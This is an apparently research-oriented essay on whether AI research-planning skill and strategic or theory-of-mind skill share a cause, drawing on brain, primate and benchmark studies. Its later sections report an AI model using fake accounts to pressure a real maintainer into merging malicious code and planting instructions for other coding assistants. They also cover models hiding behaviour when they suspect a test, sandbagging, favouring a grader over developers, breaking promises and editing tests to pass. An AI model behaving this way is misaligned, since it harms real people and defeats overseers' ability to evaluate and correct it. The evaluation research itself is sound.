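Brain imaging seems to connect strategy closely with theory of mind. Coricelli and Nagel (2009) studied a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. According to Georganas and colleagues, players who reasoned at higher levels had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead. The same region is active in theory-of-mind experiments.

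Simpler games give similar results. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal* found that playing rock-paper-scissors activated regions overlapping with those involved in theory of mind. But the game also differed from the comparison task in other ways, so thinking about an opponent may not account for all the activity. *The neural circuitry of expertise* describes a general network for inferring what others think, and a more specific one within it that is active in strategic games.

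If the medial prefrontal cortex were essential for this kind of reasoning, damage to it should make people worse strategists. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) compared 33 patients with such damage with 16 patients who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and 73 people without injuries.

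Participants played an employee who could work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employee earned credits by working when the employer inspected, or by shirking when the employer didn't. To do well over 150 rounds, participants had to consider how each choice would affect what the employer expected next. The employer was a computer program, but no participant reported doubting that it was a person.

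The patients with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as the other two groups. They also took their influence on the employer into account to a similar degree, judging by a statistical model of their choices. People who did this more tended to earn more credits, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% shared variance. But the patients took longer to decide, apparently because they needed more evidence before choosing.

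The region therefore seems to affect how quickly people make strategic decisions, but it doesn't seem necessary for understanding an opponent. The patients' brains may have adapted since the injury, and models that left out this kind of reasoning fitted the average player only slightly worse. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer from activity in a brain scan that two skills depend on the same mechanisms.

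### How primates became intelligent

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed an evolutionary reason for the two skills to be connected. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), he argued that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with one another, since finding food didn't seem to demand so much intelligence. Group life was more demanding because each animal had to anticipate how others would respond to its behaviour and change its plans when they did, which Humphrey compared to playing chess.

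*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) gives a similar argument in mathematical form. In its model, individuals who can learn what others want have a clear advantage when new situations keep arising, because they can use that knowledge to predict behaviour they have never seen. The advantage remains even if the ability brings a slight disadvantage in other ways.

Humphrey's hypothesis fits Ngo's claim that evolution hardly selected for scientific ability. The hypothesis leaves open whether social life produced general intelligence, as Yudkowsky argued, or specifically social skills. Two large studies of primates suggest different answers.

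Young children can be far ahead of chimpanzees on social tasks without being far ahead on physical ones. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children succeeded about three-quarters of the time, compared with about a third for the apes.

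But the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. Those tasks also mostly tested learning from others and communicating with them. An animal that is bad at copying a person's solution could still be good at deceiving a rival.

*The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compiled published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as nuts in shells) in 62 primate species. After the counts were adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species, all five tended to rise together, so species with more reports of tool use also tended to have more reports of deception. A single general factor summarized much of the variation.

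This supports the one-faculty view more than any of Herrmann and colleagues' results does. But it is a correlation across species, and larger brains could have improved many separate abilities at once. It doesn't show that the best tool users within a species are also the best deceivers. The two studies are compatible, since abilities could rise together across most primates while one species gained unusually strong social skills.

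### Limits of the comparison with AI

Evidence from people and animals may not apply to neural networks, which have a different origin from primate brains. If Humphrey was right, people needed social intelligence long before they did any science, whereas a network can learn physics and persuasion from the same text, in whatever order the training allows. Correlations in people may also come from causes that a network doesn't have, such as health, schooling and brain development. A stroke can spare theory of mind because of how blood vessels supply the brain, but a network's skills may not be separate in the same way.

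Most of the human evidence is also about differences between ordinary people. A child with a low theory-of-mind score for their age may still be able to lie, keep a secret and plan a surprise. Such scores are relative to other people, whereas *s*, the strategic skill an AI would need to get past its supervisors, is an absolute level.

At the extremes of ability, the link between the two skills could weaken or strengthen. Many people who run short distances well also run long ones well, but nobody is both the world's best sprinter and its best marathon runner. A very capable AI might be as specialized as those top runners. Or it might reason so well that it could work out what people will do without any special talent for understanding them.

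The studies described here tested schoolchildren, students, online volunteers, patients and animals. None selected people for being exceptional researchers, the group most relevant to a developer who wants an AI that is excellent at planning research but poor at strategy.

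## Measuring both skills in AI models

AI models are in some ways easier to test than people. An evaluator can give the same model a research problem and a negotiation, run each one a hundred times from the same starting point, and read much of the reasoning the model writes as it works. There are also dozens of models to compare, but newer models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two skills will seem correlated.

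### Tasks that differ only in the opponent

A model that plans experiments well might do badly in a negotiation game because it can't anticipate what the other side will do. But the game may also have had longer instructions or rewarded knowledge of house prices. To isolate strategic reasoning, an evaluator needs two tasks that differ only in whether an opponent adapts.

The earlier game with two tests for deception can provide such a pair. The AI under evaluation plays the experimenter for many rounds, and its score is the information it gains. In the fixed version, the deceptive model watches for each test half the time, at random, whatever the experimenter does. The best plan is to run test A every time, which gains about 0.21 bits a round. In the adaptive version, the rules and scoring stay the same, but the deceptive model works out which test the experimenter favours and watches for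 that one. An AI that keeps running A now gains about 0.05 bits a round, but it could get 0.09 by mixing the tests in the equilibrium proportions.

An AI that scores near the maximum in the fixed version but only half the maximum in the adaptive one can plan but does not anticipate its opponent. If it does badly in both, it may just be poor at probability. The opponent has to adapt quickly, because an AI could keep up with a slow one by counting how often each test had worked recently. Evaluators also need many rounds, since the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

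Both versions need the same effort at elicitation. If a company spends months building tools for research tasks and then tests strategy with a single plain prompt, the results may show a gap between the two skills that isn't in the model. Companies could easily make this mistake because they have commercial reasons to build good research tools.

### Correlations among models that are all improving

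A simple way to look for a link is to score many models on both skills and calculate the correlation. The following numbers are invented. Research scores (*R*) and strategy scores (*S*) correlate at 0.90, and each correlates at 0.93 with a measure of general capability (*G*). A partial correlation estimates how closely *R* and *S* would still go together among models with the same *G*:

$$r_{RS\cdot G} = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RG}\,r_{SG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RG}^2)(1-r_{SG}^2)}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.93^2}{1 - 0.93^2} \approx 0.26$$

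Before the adjustment, the two scores share 81% of their variance. Afterwards they share about 7%, no more than the puzzle and story scores shared among the Spanish children.

The result is fragile. If each skill correlated with general capability at 0.95 instead of 0.93, the remaining correlation would be slightly below zero, and at 0.90 it would be 0.47. A small error in measuring *G* could therefore make either view look right.

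Adjusting for general capability may also remove what the evaluator is looking for. On the one-faculty view, general capability is the ability that research and strategy share, so a low correlation after the adjustment would not be surprising. A low partial correlation is evidence only against a further link between the two skills, beyond whatever makes models good at most things.

For a developer choosing among existing models, the unadjusted correlation of 0.90 matters more. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats about 98% of the others at research has almost no chance of being below average at strategy. A developer who wanted such a model would probably have to build it.

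A less drastic correction is to compare only models released within a few months of each other. This reduces the effect of general progress over time but keeps real differences between the models. However, each period has only a few leading models, so one odd result can change the correlation a lot.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has looked for a general factor in published test results. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. The data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one scale.

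The largest component accounted for about half the variance. All the weights listed for it were positive and most were similar in size, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on science questions, programming and competition mathematics alike. A much smaller component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding video and to very difficult mathematics. An Epoch colleague noticed that the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

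Many of the scores were missing, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more correlated than they are.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve them all together. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

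These worlds closely match the one-faculty and separability views. In the contingent world, a developer who wanted a poor strategist could skip the work that improves strategy, though pretraining might supply some of the skill anyway. The developer wouldn't have that choice in the deep world.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. This small difference seems to support the deep world, but the models' release dates may explain part of both correlations. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks spanning long periods show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have had as few as five models in common. If five models were ranked at random on two tests, the correlation would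 be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

Recent progress has been less uniform. Epoch AI found that improvement had sped up on three measures, and the gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. If so, training on checkable problems does not improve all skills equally, which fits the contingent world better.

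Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Some analyses of language models have produced a single general factor, and others three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. A model's ability to do many things isn't evidence of a general factor unless its skill at one predicts its skill at the others.

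None of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch's main component tests bluffing or negotiation, so the analysis can't show whether strategic skill is part of the general factor. Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data and checking whether the scores follow general capability. A game against an adaptive opponent would be a good candidate, although outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

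### Theory of mind in a word game

Many tests of theory of mind in language models are versions of the false-belief test that use a short story about a moved object. Psychologists have written about this test since the 1980s, so a model could have learned the right answer from its training text. In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail.

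In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) adapted a board game because they wanted a test in which the only hard part was modelling other players. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane, numbered one to four. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives one public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob tries to work out the code from the hints, and so does Eve, an eavesdropper who doesn't know the keywords but can see all the earlier hints and codes. Two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct ones by Eve end the game, and Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

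The game requires no mathematics, spatial reasoning or software tools. An obvious hint from Alice helps Eve and an obscure one confuses Bob, so Alice has to keep in mind what each of them knows. Bob guesses best if he considers what Alice thinks Eve believes.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played both Alice and Bob, then replayed them with different models as Eve or Bob. The table gives averages over several replays.

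| Player | Interceptions as Eve | Games won as Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 8.3 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small distilled version | 10.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 14.0 | 17% |
| People | – | 40% |

The best eavesdroppers were DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, which are reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely on mathematics and programming, to work through a problem at length before answering. Eve's job is much like a scientist's because she has to infer something hidden from evidence that builds up over time, so it makes sense that reasoning practice would help. As Bob, Claude came closest to the human players but won less than half as often as they did. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 did well in games among language models but never won with a human partner.

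Another experiment measured perspective-taking more directly. After Alice gave her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, but the reasoning models and GPT-4o predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only pick one of 24 codes at random. Their predictions stayed the same when the prompt stressed that Eve did not know the keywords. Only Llama 3.1-70B, an older model without this kind of reasoning training, accounted for Eve having no basis for a first guess.

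Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that always predicts the true code will be right whenever Eve intercepts, or about half the time, without considering her point of view. Llama was worse than the other models at predicting Eve's exact guesses, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the reasoning models were better at taking her perspective.

Lupu and colleagues also adapted a children's test in which a sweet box turns out to contain pencils. They showed Eve the keywords and asked what a second eavesdropper would have thought they were. Most models' answers reflected that this other player could not have known. But no model passed more than 10% of the time when the prediction had to match what Eve had guessed before seeing the keywords.

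Training for mathematical reasoning therefore seems to have accompanied better code-breaking but not better perspective-taking. This modestly supports the view that the two skills are separable. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, because the models came from different companies and differed in size and training data as well as in reasoning training. Comparing one model before and after that training would be a fairer test.

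The general-purpose models also played without coaching or practice on the game, so a low score may understate what they could do. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 variants of the prompt and found that game performance depended mainly on the model, so the wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain a low score. They examined only one model trained on theory-of-mind exercises, a version of Llama 3.1-8B, and it played worse than the original.

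A more serious limitation is that these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. The results show that strong reasoning did not guarantee good perspective-taking in one generation of models, but they don't show that the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

### Diplomacy, poker and negotiation

Other games seem closer to what a supervisor would worry about. In Diplomacy, players exchange private messages, make and break alliances, and then all move at once. Good play combines persuasion with tactical calculation, so a high score doesn't show which of the two a model is good at. Negotiations have a similar problem, and their results also depend heavily on the partner. Lupu and colleagues consider such games less informative than Decrypto because they involve free conversation and frequent deception.

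Playing poker well doesn't always require a model of the opponent. A program can calculate a near-equilibrium strategy in advance and then use it against everyone. The program would be hard to beat even if it had no information about its opponents.

An evaluator could test a model on two matched versions of each of these games. People already play Diplomacy without messages, so comparing a model's results with and without them would isolate what it gains from talking. In poker, the model could face a player with fixed habits and then one who adjusts. In a negotiation, it could buy first from a seller whose lowest price follows a random rule and then from one who reacts to its offers.

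Success at a game is poor evidence of research ability. Epoch's post cites AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

### Research planning without an answer key

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the end of 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

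This shows that models can plan and carry out long pieces of work. It is weaker evidence of whether they can decide what is worth doing. Models did much worse on METR's tasks that require judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. These tasks are probably closer to conceptual alignment research than programming is.

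In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research planning more directly. They took two good papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published, and gave AI agents the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. Each paper's original authors, who knew the problem well, graded the results.

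In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. The failures were largely in planning. The agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day, never fundamentally changed their approach, and ignored some explicit rules. Research planning by definition includes revising a direction as results arrive, so these agents lacked a central part of the skill that developers want.

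Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly an approach that differs from their own. Still, the design avoids a common weakness of research benchmarks, which mostly reward progress on a score that someone else chose. In Anthropic's trials, where people supplied the score, agents readily switched methods when another worked better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score, so they had no simple signal that their approach was failing.

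These results and the ones from Decrypto don't establish that models are strong at engineering but weak at both open-ended research and perspective-taking. The Decrypto models are more than a year older than the ones METR tested in November 2026, so a difference in scores could come from the age gap as easily as from the skills tested. To tell which, researchers would need to give both kinds of test to the same models, preferably in matched versions.

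### The fake accounts

In July 2026, one model combined long technical work with an attempt to manipulate a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several of them a hacking exercise. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI left internet access on and turned off some safety filters. Nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

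UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

The most serious case was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted a malicious change to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The model also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

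This was strategic reasoning in the full sense, because the model had an aim that took many steps, a person stood in its way, and it tried to change that person's beliefs by inventing other people who seemed to agree. It did this during a technical task that also involved trying approaches, seeing them fail and choosing the next one, much as an experimenter does. One system can evidently attempt both strategic planning and research planning in the same task.

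The incident is weaker evidence of how good the model was at either skill. The attack did not have to succeed to count as an incident, and retrieving hidden data is different from choosing a research direction. Hacking also inherently involves opponents, so the case doesn't show that practicing research leads to skill at strategy. But the incident makes it hard to believe that a leading general-purpose model lacks the basic skills for manipulating people.

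Mythos 5 also often described the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated character. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that many human programmers use such assistants. They suspect "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

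When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from that. To test this in simulations, the researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

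A model's answers to questions are therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. For the same reason, a written quiz about negotiation or deceit could greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's skill at strategy.

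### Two ways to score zero

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not go through with it, they read its reasoning to see why it stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
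| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, such as trouble opening an account, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or not part of the task. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a model was unable to attack or declined to, and a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles.

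The table shows some sign of that. Attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think the increase may be partly due to more capable models getting past obstacles that stopped earlier ones. The one-faculty view would predict this, though the companies also changed many other things between these models. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room to continue, so its attack rate might have been higher in longer runs.

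The pattern then reversed at Anthropic. The models it released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, although they were not generally less capable. Either their training had improved their disposition, or they had become better at noticing when they were being tested.

### Models that recognize the test

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they therefore can't confidently credit the later models' lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

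A model that can recognize tests may look much safer than it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 98% of the evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see attacks in only 1.2% of them. The model will look about as harmless as one that attacks 1.2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test.

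The evaluator could exclude the runs in which the model voiced suspicion, but that would leave only about six of the 300. If none of those six contained an attack, the true attack rate in runs without voiced suspicion could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

A model can also look worse if it believes everything around it is simulated, because it may attack thinking that nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% may therefore be higher than it would be in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues note that its attacks still broke its instructions, whether or not the targets were real.

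A model that suspects the network is fake may act with less restraint, while one that suspects somebody is checking its behavior tends to act with more. An evaluator who counts both suspicions simply as awareness could correct the score in the wrong direction.

### Failing on purpose

A model could even hide its strategic skill deliberately. In the matched game with two tests, it would choose well in the fixed version and then keep running test A against the adaptive opponent, as though it hadn't noticed the opponent adapting. The evaluator would see good planning and poor strategy.

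To do this without being told to, a model would usually have to guess what the evaluators want to find and what they will do after each possible score. That takes strategic reasoning, so a model that was really poor at strategy would be unlikely to manage it. But training could instil a simpler habit, such as doing badly whenever a task resembles a safety test, which the model could follow without thinking about the evaluators.

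A high score on strategy deserves more trust than a low one, because a model can easily fake a weakness but can't fake a skill it lacks unless it has seen the answers or cheats. One check is to present the same problem in several forms, such as a board game, a pricing decision for a shop and a test of loyalty. A model that lacks the skill should do badly on all three. One that does well on the first two but badly on the loyalty test is probably holding back.

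Evaluators can also look for signs of intent in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the scores weren't misleading.

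This method works only as long as models write down what drives their choices. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied on written reasoning, and said they could not have understood the incident without it. But they acknowledged that this evidence comes from the models under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify it.

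## Testing whether the two skills share a cause inside a model

Companies improve many skills at once, so correlated scores across AI models can't show whether research planning and strategy use the same mechanisms. Experimenters can learn more by changing one skill in a model and measuring the other, because they can compare the changed model with an untouched copy.

### Training one skill or damaging it

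Experimenters can train a model on one skill and look for transfer to the other. They can also disable the parts of the network that one skill depends on and see whether the other survives. The two views lead to different expectations:

| Experiment | One-faculty view | Separability view |
|---|---|---|
| Train research planning, measure strategy | Strategy improves, even against opponents who adapt | Strategy hardly changes |
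| Train strategy, measure research planning | Research planning improves | Research planning hardly changes |
| Disable what strategy depends on, measure research planning | Research planning gets much worse | Research planning mostly survives |

All of these experiments need a control task, because two skills can fail together without either depending on the other. For example, damage that leaves a model unable to follow a long sentence will lower its score on almost any test. Experimenters should therefore also measure something that has little to do with either skill, such as copying out a passage of text. Training experiments need the same check, because a model that has only learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it will improve on many tests at once.

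A lack of transfer can mislead too. Training sometimes overwrites skills the model already had, and the loss could hide a benefit.

### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, a form of poker with only three cards, and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and it was rewarded only for the result of the game. The training included no mathematics problems. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

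| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Practice at competitive games improved reasoning in all five models, as the one-faculty view predicts. But the gains were large only for the three base models, which had not yet gone through the usual training in answering questions. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

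Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against one of Google's models, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%. A model that does worse than chance is probably making illegal moves or failing to state its moves clearly. Part of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to give a usable answer.

The benchmarks also consist of exam questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about research planning.

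### Reasoning habits or opponent modelling

Games could help a model with mathematics by teaching it to think about its opponent, or by teaching it habits of reasoning that are useful anywhere. Most of Liu and colleagues' evidence supports the second explanation.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for particular reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from the model they were training. Late in training, that model worked through possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. It calculated expected values (averages weighted by probability) in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

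None of these habits requires reasoning about another mind. In one poker hand, the model held a jack, the lowest card, and had to fold or call. Folding would lose one chip. Calling would lose two, because a jack can't beat either of the other cards. The model could work this out without considering what its opponent believed.

In another hand, the model came closer to opponent modelling. It noted that its opponent had held a king in both earlier rounds and considered exploiting the opponent's style of play. Liu and colleagues give this as an example of pattern recognition, but they also use that label for noticing that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. We therefore can't tell from their count of patterns how often the model was reasoning about its opponent.

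When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, apparently because it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. But its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play, which suggests that knowing an opponent's habits was not what helped with mathematics.

An opponent that keeps improving might teach a deeper kind of modelling. But it also makes the problems harder as the model improves, which would help even if the model never thought about the opponent. A single-player puzzle that became harder at the same rate would separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues don't report such a control, but they cite earlier work in which single-player visual games also improved performance in mathematics, so an opponent is evidently not always necessary.

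Self-play may also be a poor way to learn about other minds, since the opponent is a copy of the player. A model can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the same position, but that won't help much in predicting a supervisor who has different knowledge and aims.

A failure during development suggests that much of the benefit comes from written reasoning. The training procedure normally subtracts the average result for each role, so that a model gets no credit for an advantage such as moving first. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. It kept playing, but its average benchmark score fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%. Training without the correction may also have harmed the model in other ways.

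### From mathematics to other skills

SPIRAL measured transfer from strategy to technical reasoning, but a developer who wants a poor strategist worries about the opposite direction. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, at least started from technical training. They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. These are the average scores in percent:

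| Type of test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught the model a lot of mathematics, but they had opposite effects on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared more than 20 existing models. So the amount of transfer between two skills can depend on the training method, and two developers who train on the same problems could reach different conclusions about whether the skills are separate.

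The gains in other reasoning are weaker evidence that mathematical training spreads than they first appear, because about two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain came from one of the four tests, on planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Gains on the other three were smaller: science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, programming from 29.7% to 40.6%, and medical questions from 37.6% to 40.2%. Better mathematics can't explain why a third copy, which imitated short solutions without extended reasoning, reached 69.3% on the planning test, since its mathematics average rose only to 32.3%. The base model may already have known much of what the planning test required and needed practice mainly in answering questions.

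Huan and colleagues also compared the words each copy favoured with the original model's. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning had mainly changed the model's use of logical connectives, such as "but" and "so". Imitation had changed its use of many kinds of words, including some unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that general reasoning habits carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to stop and write "but" when a step looks wrong could do the same in programming, and perhaps in planning how to deceive someone.

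We don't know whether mathematical training would improve strategic skill, because none of the tests involved negotiation, deception or theory of mind. The matched game with two tests for deception would be a good way to find out. If mathematical training improved a model's score only in the version where the deceptive model ignores the experimenter's choices, that would support the view that the two skills are separable. If the score also improved against a deceptive model that adapts, that would support the view that they rely on one faculty.

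### Learning what the grader rewards

Training may also produce strategic skill by rewarding it directly. During reinforcement learning, a model can earn more reward by working out what gets a high score from its grader, the program or other model that evaluates its attempts.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models try to please their grader. They had to distinguish such models from ones that try to do what their developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

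The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and someone else wanted different things. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then used the quotation marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

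They applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, so the increase seems specific to graders.

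Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Before it was trained on any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so most of the change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

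Højmark and colleagues also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The training had taught both models to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

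The researchers gave the models a belief about the grader, and the results show what the models did with it. A model could follow that belief faithfully and still be bad at working out what an unfamiliar judge wants. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the models' disposition than of their skill at modelling others.

The evidence about o3 also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The result could mean either that Olmo does not seek reward or that the method did not suit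 it.

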